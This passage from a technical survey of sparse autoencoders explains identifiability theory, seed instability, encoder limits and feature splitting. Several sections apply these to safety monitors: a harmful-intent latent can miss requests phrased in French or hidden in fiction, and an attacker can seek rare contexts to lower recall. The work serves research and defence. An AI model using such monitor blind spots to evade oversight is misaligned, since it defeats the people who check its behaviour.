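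The theorem also requires the factors to be "K-rich" (K is the paper's symbol for k). Every set of k factors must occur together, and the codes for each set must not fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. No finite dataset can meet this requirement when k is at least 2, because a finite number of codes always fits on a finite number of lines. Many natural concepts also violate it. For example, a token cannot start with both C and D, so those two factors are never active together.

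Peng and colleagues' theorem shows what would follow if a language model's activations had an exact sparse description. They say explicitly that it does not prove that atomic features exist, and they remark that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the premise. Trained SAEs also leave reconstruction error, which the theorem assumes is zero.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. A dictionary of m atoms recovers a factor if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all factors beyond the m most common. The result holds when no factor almost always accompanies another, the sparsity limit is right, and training brings the loss within a constant multiple of the lowest possible.

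The guarantee covers few factors. If the i-th most common factor occurs in proportion to 1/i², a dictionary of 16,384 atoms is guaranteed to contain only on the order of 128 factors, though the group's simulations recovered far more. Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, not on a language model's residual stream.

### A stable dictionary with unsettled codes

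Nelson and colleagues proved that even if every training run produced the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. Their construction places four atoms in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is the sum of the first two atoms, each multiplied by 1.4, and also the sum of the last two. One encoder can use the first pair and another the second. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active latents, but they share no active latents.

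The theorem shows that dictionaries with this fault exist, but not that trained SAEs have it. To exclude the fault, Nelson and colleagues rely on their approximate version of RIP. For the supports S and S′ of two independently drawn inputs, this version requires the RIP inequality to hold, at some level δ, only for codes whose nonzero entries lie in S or S′. Combinations of atoms that never arise in the data therefore don't affect whether the condition is met.

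They then proved that two SAEs must nearly agree, on both dictionary and codes, under these conditions:

- Both SAEs have small reconstruction error on almost every input.
- Both dictionaries satisfy approximate RIP.
- The supports are varied enough. For any atom, two random inputs must sometimes share that atom and no other, and no two atoms may always occur together.
- The values within each support vary in all k dimensions.

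If everything else is fixed, the remaining disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The result therefore describes a limit that real SAEs are far from. The experiments also score a dictionary by its average distortion, while δ depends on the worst case, so a good score does not show that the condition holds.

Nelson and colleagues strengthened the last assumption and repaired the proof after the paper was accepted. They found that the original assumption was too weak when they used an OpenAI model to help formalise the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

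### What training finds

The SAE loss is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum that is not the best solution overall. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proved that, with high probability, there is a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with noise and some outliers in the data. The proof is for an L1 objective in which each activation gets its best possible code, rather than the code an SAE's encoder would give it.

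The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at the size of an SAE. The total overlap between any atom and k others must be at most 1/4, which at the Gemma size allows at most 12 active atoms even in the best possible dictionary. The number of samples required grows as dn³, which is about 10¹⁶ at this size if the constant is one. The theorem also does not rule out other minima or show that training reaches the good one. An earlier draft, *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), describes a global version of the result as a remaining challenge because the problem is non-convex.

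For SAEs, the simplest test is to repeat training with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave each run the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximise the average similarity. They called a latent shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The runs shared 42% of latents for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

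Training with more seeds kept producing new latents. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent assigned to it as a match in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. So a second run may not learn the same latent, even if it is interpretable.

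Agreement between runs was lower for wider SAEs and for TopK SAEs with a higher k, and it increased with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local minima of the loss.

In their own seed comparison on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues also tried three changes to the TopK SAE. AbsTopK allows negative values, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. iSAE adds a penalty for poor approximate RIP. iSAE-ME keeps that penalty and replaces the single encoder pass with five iterative steps. The table shows the results with 40 latents active on each input. Support overlap is the share of latents active in either run's code that are active in both.

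| Variant | Squared error | Dictionary similarity (cosine) | Support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

A support overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents are the same in both runs. The cosine of 0.81 between matched atoms corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and it can't be compared directly with the overlap because the two measures have different scales. OMP did no better with the same TopK dictionaries, so the encoder is not the only source of disagreement.

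iSAE-ME has the lowest error in the table and is also slightly less stable than the TopK baseline. On an image model the gap was larger, with an overlap of 0.36 against 0.52. Better reconstruction therefore does not imply more reproducible latents. On synthetic data with a true sparse dictionary, the same variant was almost perfectly stable, with a similarity of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation accounts for most of the gap on real activations, though they also allow that the SAEs may be too small. A third possibility is that real activations do not come from a single sparse dictionary.

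The amount of training data affects stability more than it affects reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. By the same 0.7 standard for shared latents, 2% of the latents in an SAE trained on 5 million activations matched the reference, as did 29% in one trained on 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations and closer at 25 million.

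Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it. More data removes only the disagreement between dictionaries that comes from sampling.

### Where the unstable latents lie

Disagreement between runs is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost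 none. This measure compares only decoder directions and lets several latents match the same one, so the 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia.

The unstable latents had little effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compare their effects fairly. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly referred to surface patterns such as parts of words and punctuation.

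Yet the atoms of the unstable latents were concentrated in a region with fewer effective dimensions. That region was much the same from run to run, but the runs appear to have learned different axes within it. The pair of factors that always occur together behaves in the same way, since the data determine the plane they span but not the two directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic factors confined to a low-dimensional subspace, where SAEs found the subspace but not the individual factors. For a monitor, this would mean that a group of latents retains some information even when no single latent carries it reliably.

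### Reproducible latents can still be wrong

If two runs give different dictionaries, at most one is the true one, so an SAE that reliably finds the true dictionary must be stable. But a stable method can still be wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gives essentially the same answer every time. Its directions are all at right angles, though, so they cannot be the atoms of a model that uses superposition. SAEs can also agree because they shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this explains some of the similarity that other researchers found between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

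Checking whether an SAE has found the true factors requires data whose factors are already known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 factors active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and the correct L0. When all factors were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of the 3,200, counting a factor as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.) The three SAEs that recovered almost no factors still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

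When factor frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in real text, all four SAE types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the factors, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered factors were among the most common, and the rare ones had no matching atom. This suggests that an SAE may fail to isolate a rare dangerous concept.

This test is severe, however, because by the phase-transition formula of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovering codes with 20 active factors out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the data had. Even a solver with the true dictionary would probably make errors. But TopK succeeded in the equal-frequency case, so the directions were learnable there, and density alone does not explain why the other three failed.

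*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a less crowded test, with 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. The same formula puts the number of dimensions needed at about 420. The factors have unequal frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy in which specific factors occur only with general ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs 4,096 latents, reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer latents than there are concepts. Since every activation in the test really is a sparse sum of directions, an architecture that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model.

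Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried five architectures, and none was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best and made the best detectors, despite poor reconstruction. SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder reconstructed well but learned worse directions, so reconstruction error would have ranked these two types in the wrong order. The researchers concluded that the more flexible encoder lowers its error by exploiting chance overlaps between atoms.

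On real activations, researchers can instead check whether an SAE scores better than one that could not have learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first kept the decoder fixed at its random starting values, and the second did the same with the encoder directions. The third let each atom move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

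These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing of facts. Explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85. The third version still allows some learning, since an atom that starts at right angles to a true direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, though not the 0.7 that the seed comparisons require. The results show that an SAE can score well on these benchmarks without having the right atoms, but not that trained SAEs learn nothing.

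Korznikov and colleagues designed the third version after noticing that an ordinary SAE's loss levels off early, while its atoms are still close to their random starting points. They suggest that training may lower the error through many small adjustments without moving the atoms far. If so, this would also help explain why a new seed gives a different dictionary.

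## Why a single encoder pass can miss the right code

An SAE with a perfect dictionary could still give wrong readings, because its encoder also has to find the right code. Basis pursuit and OMP solve a new problem for every activation, whereas an SAE applies the same matrix, bias and nonlinear function to each one in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the work is done once in training and reused for all later inputs. In a test in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an ordinary SAE's encoder ran about 11,000 times faster than OMP.

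The amortisation gap is the extra loss from using a single encoder pass instead of finding the best code for each activation. For a fixed dictionary, let J(x, z) be the training loss on an activation x when its code is z. If f(x) is the encoder's code and z* is the code with the lowest loss, the gap is the average of J(x, f(x)) − J(x, z*), which is never negative. When the true code is known, researchers often measure how far f(x) is from it instead. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives two conditions for a gap of zero: the encoder must be expressive enough to return an optimal code for every activation, and training must find such an encoder. The first condition can fail with a dictionary of only three atoms.

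### Three atoms in a plane

In this example, three unit-length atoms lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0) for chemistry, d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for harmful intent and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for French text. Codes must be nonnegative and have at most two active atoms.

Every point in the plane has exactly one such code. The three atoms sum to zero, so two codes give the same activation only if they differ by the same amount in every entry. Exactly one code for each activation has zero as its smallest entry. That is the valid code, and a solver can find it.

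Now suppose that one encoder row e, with bias a, always returns the chemistry value exactly. If an activation contains z₁ of chemistry and z₂ of harmful intent, the row's output is

z₁(e · d₁) + z₂(e · d₂) + a

This has to equal z₁ for all positive z₁ and z₂, so e · d₁ = 1, e · d₂ = 0 and a = 0. Activations that combine chemistry with French text also require e · d₃ = 0. The row e is therefore at right angles to both d₂ and d₃, which span the plane, so e must be zero. This contradicts e · d₁ = 1. The nonlinear function doesn't remove this contradiction, because ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all leave the values of active latents unchanged.

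A single encoder pass can miss a concept entirely, even when the concept's atom is exactly right. Suppose each encoder row equals its atom, and an activation contains 3 units of chemistry and 1 unit of harmful intent. The encoder's outputs are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, and ReLU turns them into the code (2.5, 0, 0), so the latent for harmful intent is zero even though the concept is present.

A different row, (0, 1.15), can fix this case. It is at right angles to chemistry, so it gives the correct value for harmful intent whenever chemistry is the other active concept. But when the other concept is French text, the row gives the value of harmful intent minus the value of French. For an activation with 1 of harmful intent and 1.5 of French, the result is −0.5, which the encoder outputs as zero.

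No other row would avoid such errors. Harmful intent is present in a 240-degree wedge of the plane, but a ReLU latent is active only on one side of a straight line, which can't contain a wedge that wide. A TopK encoder compares the latents, so it can pick the right pair here whenever two concepts are active, but the values will still be wrong. Refitting the pair's values by least squares would correct them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on a sparsely connected SAE, the encoder and a one-shot version of OMP chose supports that overlapped by about 82%, and that the refit lowered the relative error by 0.024.

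### The general theorem and its scope

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved the same result for any number of factors. Suppose a network stores n factors in d < n dimensions, with up to k ≥ 2 factors active at once. If the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property (RIP) and d is large enough for a solver to recover every code, an encoder made of one linear layer and a nonlinear function still cannot recover them all.

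The proof starts with n activations that each contain one factor. The encoder's outputs before the ReLU form an n × n table, with a row per activation and a column per latent. The diagonal entries must equal the true values, and every other entry must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it. Activations can also contain two factors, in which case their outputs are sums of two rows. For latent 1 to stay correct when factor 2 is added to factor 1, factor 2 must contribute exactly zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so all off-diagonal entries are zero and the table has rank n. But the activations have only d dimensions, with d < n, so the rank is at most d, which is a contradiction.

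This worst-case result shows that some codes must come out wrong, but not how many or by how much, and it counts any inexact value as a failure. Earlier work on simple autoencoders, which O'Neill and colleagues discuss, found that a single ReLU layer can recover the right support with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The results are compatible because interference between random directions mostly cancels, as in Vompa's analysis of linear reading. How much the gap matters in practice depends on how often real inputs resemble the bad cases. The theorem does not cover encoders with several layers or repeated passes, because the input to their last nonlinear step need not be a linear function of the activation.

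To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 factors in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They paired each latent with a factor and averaged the correlations between their values, so a perfect code scores 1. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the single-pass encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, a solver that started from the SAE's codes did best. The phase-transition formula gives a minimum of about ten dimensions for this data, so even a good solver would make errors with eight. A second test used 1,000 factors in 200 dimensions with 20 active, which is clearly above the transition. The extra layer's advantage was slightly larger in that test.

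O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents. The encoder with an extra layer had a lower error than the standard SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active latents. Automatic descriptions of its latents also predicted their activity much better (a median F1 score of 0.83 against about 0.6). An iterative solver had a higher error than the SAE and no better F1 score, which the researchers attribute to poor training. The F1 scores are weak evidence that the codes are correct, since SAEs with largely random atoms can also score well on interpretability.

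### New combinations of familiar factors

The row that detects harmful intent correctly beside chemistry but not beside French text fails on some combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested encoders for this kind of failure by training on some combinations of factors and testing on others. In their training data, factor 1 appears only with factors from the first half of the list. Factors from the second half also appear, but never with factor 1. In the test data, factor 1 is always active, and all the other active factors come from the second half. Each active factor has a random value between 0 and 1, and the task is to decide whether factor 1 is above 0.5.

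The comparison included SAEs with several encoder types, linear probes on the raw activations, and two methods based on the iterative solver FISTA. One of these, an oracle, was given the true dictionary, while the other, DL-FISTA, learned its own by alternating between solving for the codes and updating the atoms. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on each method's codes.

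The oracle classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size from 50 to 10,000 factors, so the task is solvable. The SAE codes reached correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5, even on familiar combinations and even when the activations had more dimensions than a solver needs.

More training data did not close the gap between SAEs and DL-FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 100 factors, ten of them active, and increased the training set from 100 samples to 100,000. DL-FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. With 1,000 samples or more, DL-FISTA classified about 88% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 68% for linear probes and less for the SAE codes.

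### Encoder or dictionary?

The poor codes in these results could come from a poor encoder or from wrong atoms. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Correlations with the true factors stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zeros made no difference, because the L1 problem is convex and both starting points lead to the same answer.

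The atoms were also poor. With 100 factors, most SAE types learned atoms further from the true directions than DL-FISTA's, which had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. With 5,000 factors, neither approach found the directions, with similarities of about 0.2 to 0.35. Correcting the atoms' lengths didn't help because they were already right. The researchers concluded that the dictionary is the main limit and that learning dictionaries at scale is the central open problem.

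Their evidence supports this conclusion for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but less clearly for TopK. With 100 factors, the TopK atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on the TopK dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the latents the TopK encoder activated were correct, so the dictionary was good but the encoder lost much of the information. TopK was also the exception in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

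Barin-Pacela and colleagues also describe their results inconsistently. They write in the main text that changing the encoder does not meaningfully improve results, but in an appendix that it consistently helps, most of all on new combinations. With 5,000 factors and a better-chosen sparsity penalty, FISTA raised the correlation for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, a real gain but still far below the oracle. For TopK, they write in one passage that the accuracy of its atoms vanishes at large sizes, but in a figure caption they report a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size.

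Two features of the experiments may exaggerate the failure of SAEs. First, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions were barely sparse. They activated about 90% of their latents when ten of 100 factors were active, so training put little pressure on each atom to align with one factor. Second, the comparison across sizes used only 5,000 training samples. With 5,000 factors and ten active at a time, each factor occurs in about ten samples, so a lack of data may partly explain the poor dictionaries at that size.

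Nelson and colleagues separated the effects of the encoder and the dictionary more cleanly in experiments on synthetic data with 4,096 true atoms in 768 dimensions. AbsTopK SAEs, which allow negative values, learned similar dictionaries in every run. When the researchers applied OMP to those dictionaries, the supports from two runs overlapped by 91%, compared with only 49% when they used the SAEs' own single-pass encoders. The dictionaries therefore allowed more consistent codes than the encoders produced.

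Nelson and colleagues then used an encoder with five steps, each of which computes

z_new = AbsTopK(S z_old + W(x − b))

starting from a code of zeros. The learned matrix S lets the latents that are already active change the values of the others, which a single pass cannot do. In the three-atom example, if we use ReLU and choose S so that it subtracts the overlaps between atoms, the first step gives (2.5, 0, 0) as before. What chemistry leaves unexplained then points partly towards harmful intent, so the second step gives (2.5, 0.75, 0), and later steps approach the true code (3, 1, 0).

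This change reduced the squared error on the synthetic data from 0.318 to 0.001. In the harder case where the true atoms were clustered, the error was only 0.040. The single-pass encoder was therefore the main problem on this data, whereas the problem in the data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues was mostly poor dictionaries. This difference is plausible because the size of the error from either the encoder or the dictionary depends on how well training has already dealt with the other.

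### Better encoders on real activations

The benefit is much smaller on language models. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues lowered the error but made runs agree less, and its accuracy at detecting labelled concepts was 0.908, against 0.909 for an ordinary TopK SAE. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* similarly reports that solving for the code of each input only very slightly reduced the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error, which no linear function of the activation can predict. If the encoder were the main problem on real activations, these changes should have helped more.

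A stronger encoder can even make dictionary learning worse. The matching-pursuit SAEs, for example, reconstructed the data well but learned worse directions. To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions in their synthetic data from 256 to 1,536. Directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other SAE types reconstructed the data less well, but the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better, even though their atoms matched the true directions less well.

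Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether learning a dictionary with a solver helps on Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 atoms and eight text-classification tasks. They trained a classifier on each method's codes and averaged the test accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79% |
| TopK SAE codes | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |

DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six, but its average lead over the raw activations was less than 0.2 percentage points. On the smaller Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA's codes scored 92.38%, while SAE codes and raw activations both scored 92.21%. On one Gemma task, classifying news by topic, the SAE scored 94.62% and the raw activations 94.55%. This difference is well within the statistical error, but it is an exception to the researchers' statement that SAE codes never do better than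 raw activations.

These results show that a solver can handle a dictionary of realistic size. They don't isolate the amortisation gap, because DL-FISTA and the TopK SAE differ in their dictionaries as well as in how they find codes. They also don't test new combinations of concepts because, unlike in the synthetic experiments, no combinations were withheld from the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds combinations in this way.

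### What a new combination means for a safety monitor

Suppose an engineer chooses a latent for harmful intent and sets its alarm threshold using English prompts about chemistry. A user then makes a harmful request in French or hides one in fiction. The model may represent harmful intent as strongly as before, but the encoder may assign part of it to other latents or cancel it out.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyzed a simple version of this problem with a linear probe. Three factors share two dimensions, and the probe must raise an alarm when factor 1 exceeds a safety threshold. The training data pair factor 1 only with factor 2, and the test data pair it with factor 3. A probe that makes no mistakes in training then makes errors on the test data, all of them false negatives. When the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others, their formula gives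 an accuracy of 75%. Half of the test cases are above the threshold, so the probe misses half of the dangerous cases.

The errors are all misses because of how these three directions are arranged. In other arrangements, an unfamiliar co-occurring direction could raise the reading and cause false alarms instead.

A more powerful encoder does not necessarily solve the problem. In the same two-dimensional setting, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer with 256 units. It recovered the factors almost perfectly for familiar pairs, but assigned every activation from the new pair to a pair it had seen in training, because training had only required it to encode familiar pairs. A solver with the correct dictionary is not biased toward familiar pairs, because it computes each code from the activation and the atoms alone.

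Their larger experiments included a test resembling how an engineer would pick a latent. For each method, they chose the single latent that best separated high from low values of factor 1 on familiar combinations, then measured how well it separated them on new combinations. The score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 100 factors, the SAE latents scored between 0.5 and 0.85, regardless of the amount of training data. With 1,000 factors, the scores for both the SAEs and DL-FISTA approached 0.5 as more factors became active.

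Real monitors may do better than this, because SAEs train on a broad range of text, and never combining one factor with half of the others is a severe restriction. If 50 concepts are active at once, almost every text is strictly a new combination, and SAEs could not work at all unless most of these combinations were harmless. The risk is greatest for concepts that appear in only a few kinds of context in the training data. This is likely true of rare dangerous concepts, and an attacker can deliberately look for unusual contexts.

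An engineer can test for this weakness by withholding one combination, such as harmful requests in French, when choosing the latent and its threshold. The engineer then measures recall on the withheld prompts. If recall is low, running a solver on the same dictionary can help locate the fault. If the solver recovers the missing concept, the encoder is the likely cause. If it doesn't, the dictionary is more likely at fault, and a better encoder alone will not fix the monitor.

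## Feature splitting: one concept spread over several latents

A monitor can also have low recall because no single latent covers the whole concept. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad latent of a smaller SAE with several narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer language model and named the effect in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

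One of the three latents responded mainly to letters in base64 text, and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't notice at first. Together, the three seemed to cover everything the original latent had. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller one gives a coarser summary of the same set. If so, the choice of dictionary size would matter little.

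### Why a wider SAE splits its latents

Splitting can lower the training loss without adding any information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one per combination, and use only one for the blue square.

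Suppose the directions for blue and square are at right angles, and a blue square has a value of 1 along each. Two separate latents then incur an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent for the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. A TopK SAE does not penalise the size of values, but combining the latents still helps because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

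Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, showed that with enough latents, the best dictionary under an L1 penalty gives each activation its own atom, except that activations on the same ray from the bias can share one. The penalty favors this splitting because, if an activation uses two atoms that point in different directions, replacing them with one that points straight at the activation always lowers the penalty. Shi and colleagues describe a data distribution on which even a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

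Dorrell also proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a latent for "dog" and a latent for "labrador" that is active only when "dog" is. Splitting removes the conflict by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. The proof assumes that every activation gets its best possible code, which a real encoder does not guarantee. But Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in an L1 SAE for GPT-2 small and found none that broke the optimality condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did break it on other kinds of text, namely French and program code. On French Wikipedia, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

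### Detecting a split

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) developed a test for splitting on a task with known answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and recorded the activation at that word's token. One SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, split words starting with L between two latents, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L".

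The test uses k-sparse probes. The researchers trained a linear classifier on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained a new classifier on those alone. They then increased k one step at a time and counted an added latent as another part of the concept if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. When k went from one to two, the score for L jumped because the second latent supplied the missing case, while the score for N hardly changed.

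Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 after seeing that clear splits raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1. The test can miss a concept that is divided very finely. If 64 latents each cover an equal share of a concept and produce no false positives, no latent added after the first raises F1 by as much as 0.03. The first latent's very low score would still show that something was wrong. Like any probe, the test also works only for labelled concepts.

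Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting necessarily harmful, since the parts are easy to identify and some tasks benefit from separate latents for upper and lower case.

### Splits, new concepts and mergers

A larger SAE subdivides the latents of a smaller one and also captures information the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths by moving latents from the larger SAE into the smaller, a method they call SAE stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which now contributes to the reconstruction twice. In that case, they remove the old latents that overlap with the new one.

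Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 small they instead classed a latent as new if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new relative to an SAE with 768 latents. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much.

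Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues had also seen latents both split and merge as their SAEs grew wider, so the latents of successive SAEs did not form a simple tree.

An engineer who monitors a model for harmful intent has to handle these cases differently. If the concept has split into latents for weapons, drugs and fraud, the engineer has to monitor all three. If the SAE has no latent for fraud, monitoring more of its latents will not help, but a wider SAE might. A merged latent for harmful requests about chemistry looks like a good detector if the test prompts are all about chemistry, but it misses harmful requests about other topics.

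### Watching one part or all of them

Suppose the cases of a concept are split equally among n latents, and each latent is active on a fraction r of its own cases and on none of the others. A detector based on one latent has a recall of r/n, while one that fires when any of the n latents is active has a recall of r.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the harmful ones are split equally among four latents. Each latent fires on four of its five harmful prompts and on three harmless ones, and no two latents fire on the same harmless prompt.

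| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four latents | 4 | 3 | 20% | 57% |
| All four latents | 16 | 12 | 80% | 57% |
| One unsplit latent | 16 | 3 | 80% | 84% |

Watching all four latents quadruples recall with no loss of precision, since correct flags and false alarms increase in proportion. Splitting is still a disadvantage, because a single broad latent with the same recall and only three false alarms would be more precise. The engineer also has to find all four latents. If they choose one using only prompts about weapons, they will measure a recall of 80% on those prompts and may never notice that it is 20% overall.

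A concept can also split across latents that are active at the same time, each carrying a fraction of its strength. Suppose a concept has a value of 1 and four latents pointing in nearly the same direction each carry 0.25 of it. An alarm that triggers when any one of them reaches 0.3 would miss the concept, even though they sum to 1. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that a smaller share of latents passed its test for specialised roles in attention in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B than in one for Gemma 2 9B. The Llama SAE had twice as many latents, and the paper suggests this kind of dilution as one possible reason for the difference.

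### Fragments of visual concepts

Splitting is easy to see in image models. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and computes an activation for each. When an SAE encodes those activations, it often divides one object among several latents. The map of where a latent is active then has holes inside the object, and neighbouring patches of the same surface activate different latents.

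In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), Mencattini and colleagues propose two causes of feature splitting. The first is that, at a fixed level of sparsity, latents that mix pieces of different concepts can reconstruct activations better than latents that each match one concept. The second is that the SAE loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each patch. Shuffling an image's patches leaves this sum unchanged, so training does not favour a latent that covers a whole wall over one that covers scattered bits of it. Real patches are not independent, however, and a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

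Spatial-SAE, an alternative to the standard SAE, splits each patch's code into a part estimated from the neighbouring patches and a part for local detail, and penalises differences between neighbours in the first part. On synthetic images with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than the matching standard SAE in every comparison for TopK and BatchTopK, and in about 86% of comparisons for ReLU. Removing the penalty while keeping the two-part code lowered the F1 score by up to 6.9 percentage points, so part of the gain came from the penalty itself.

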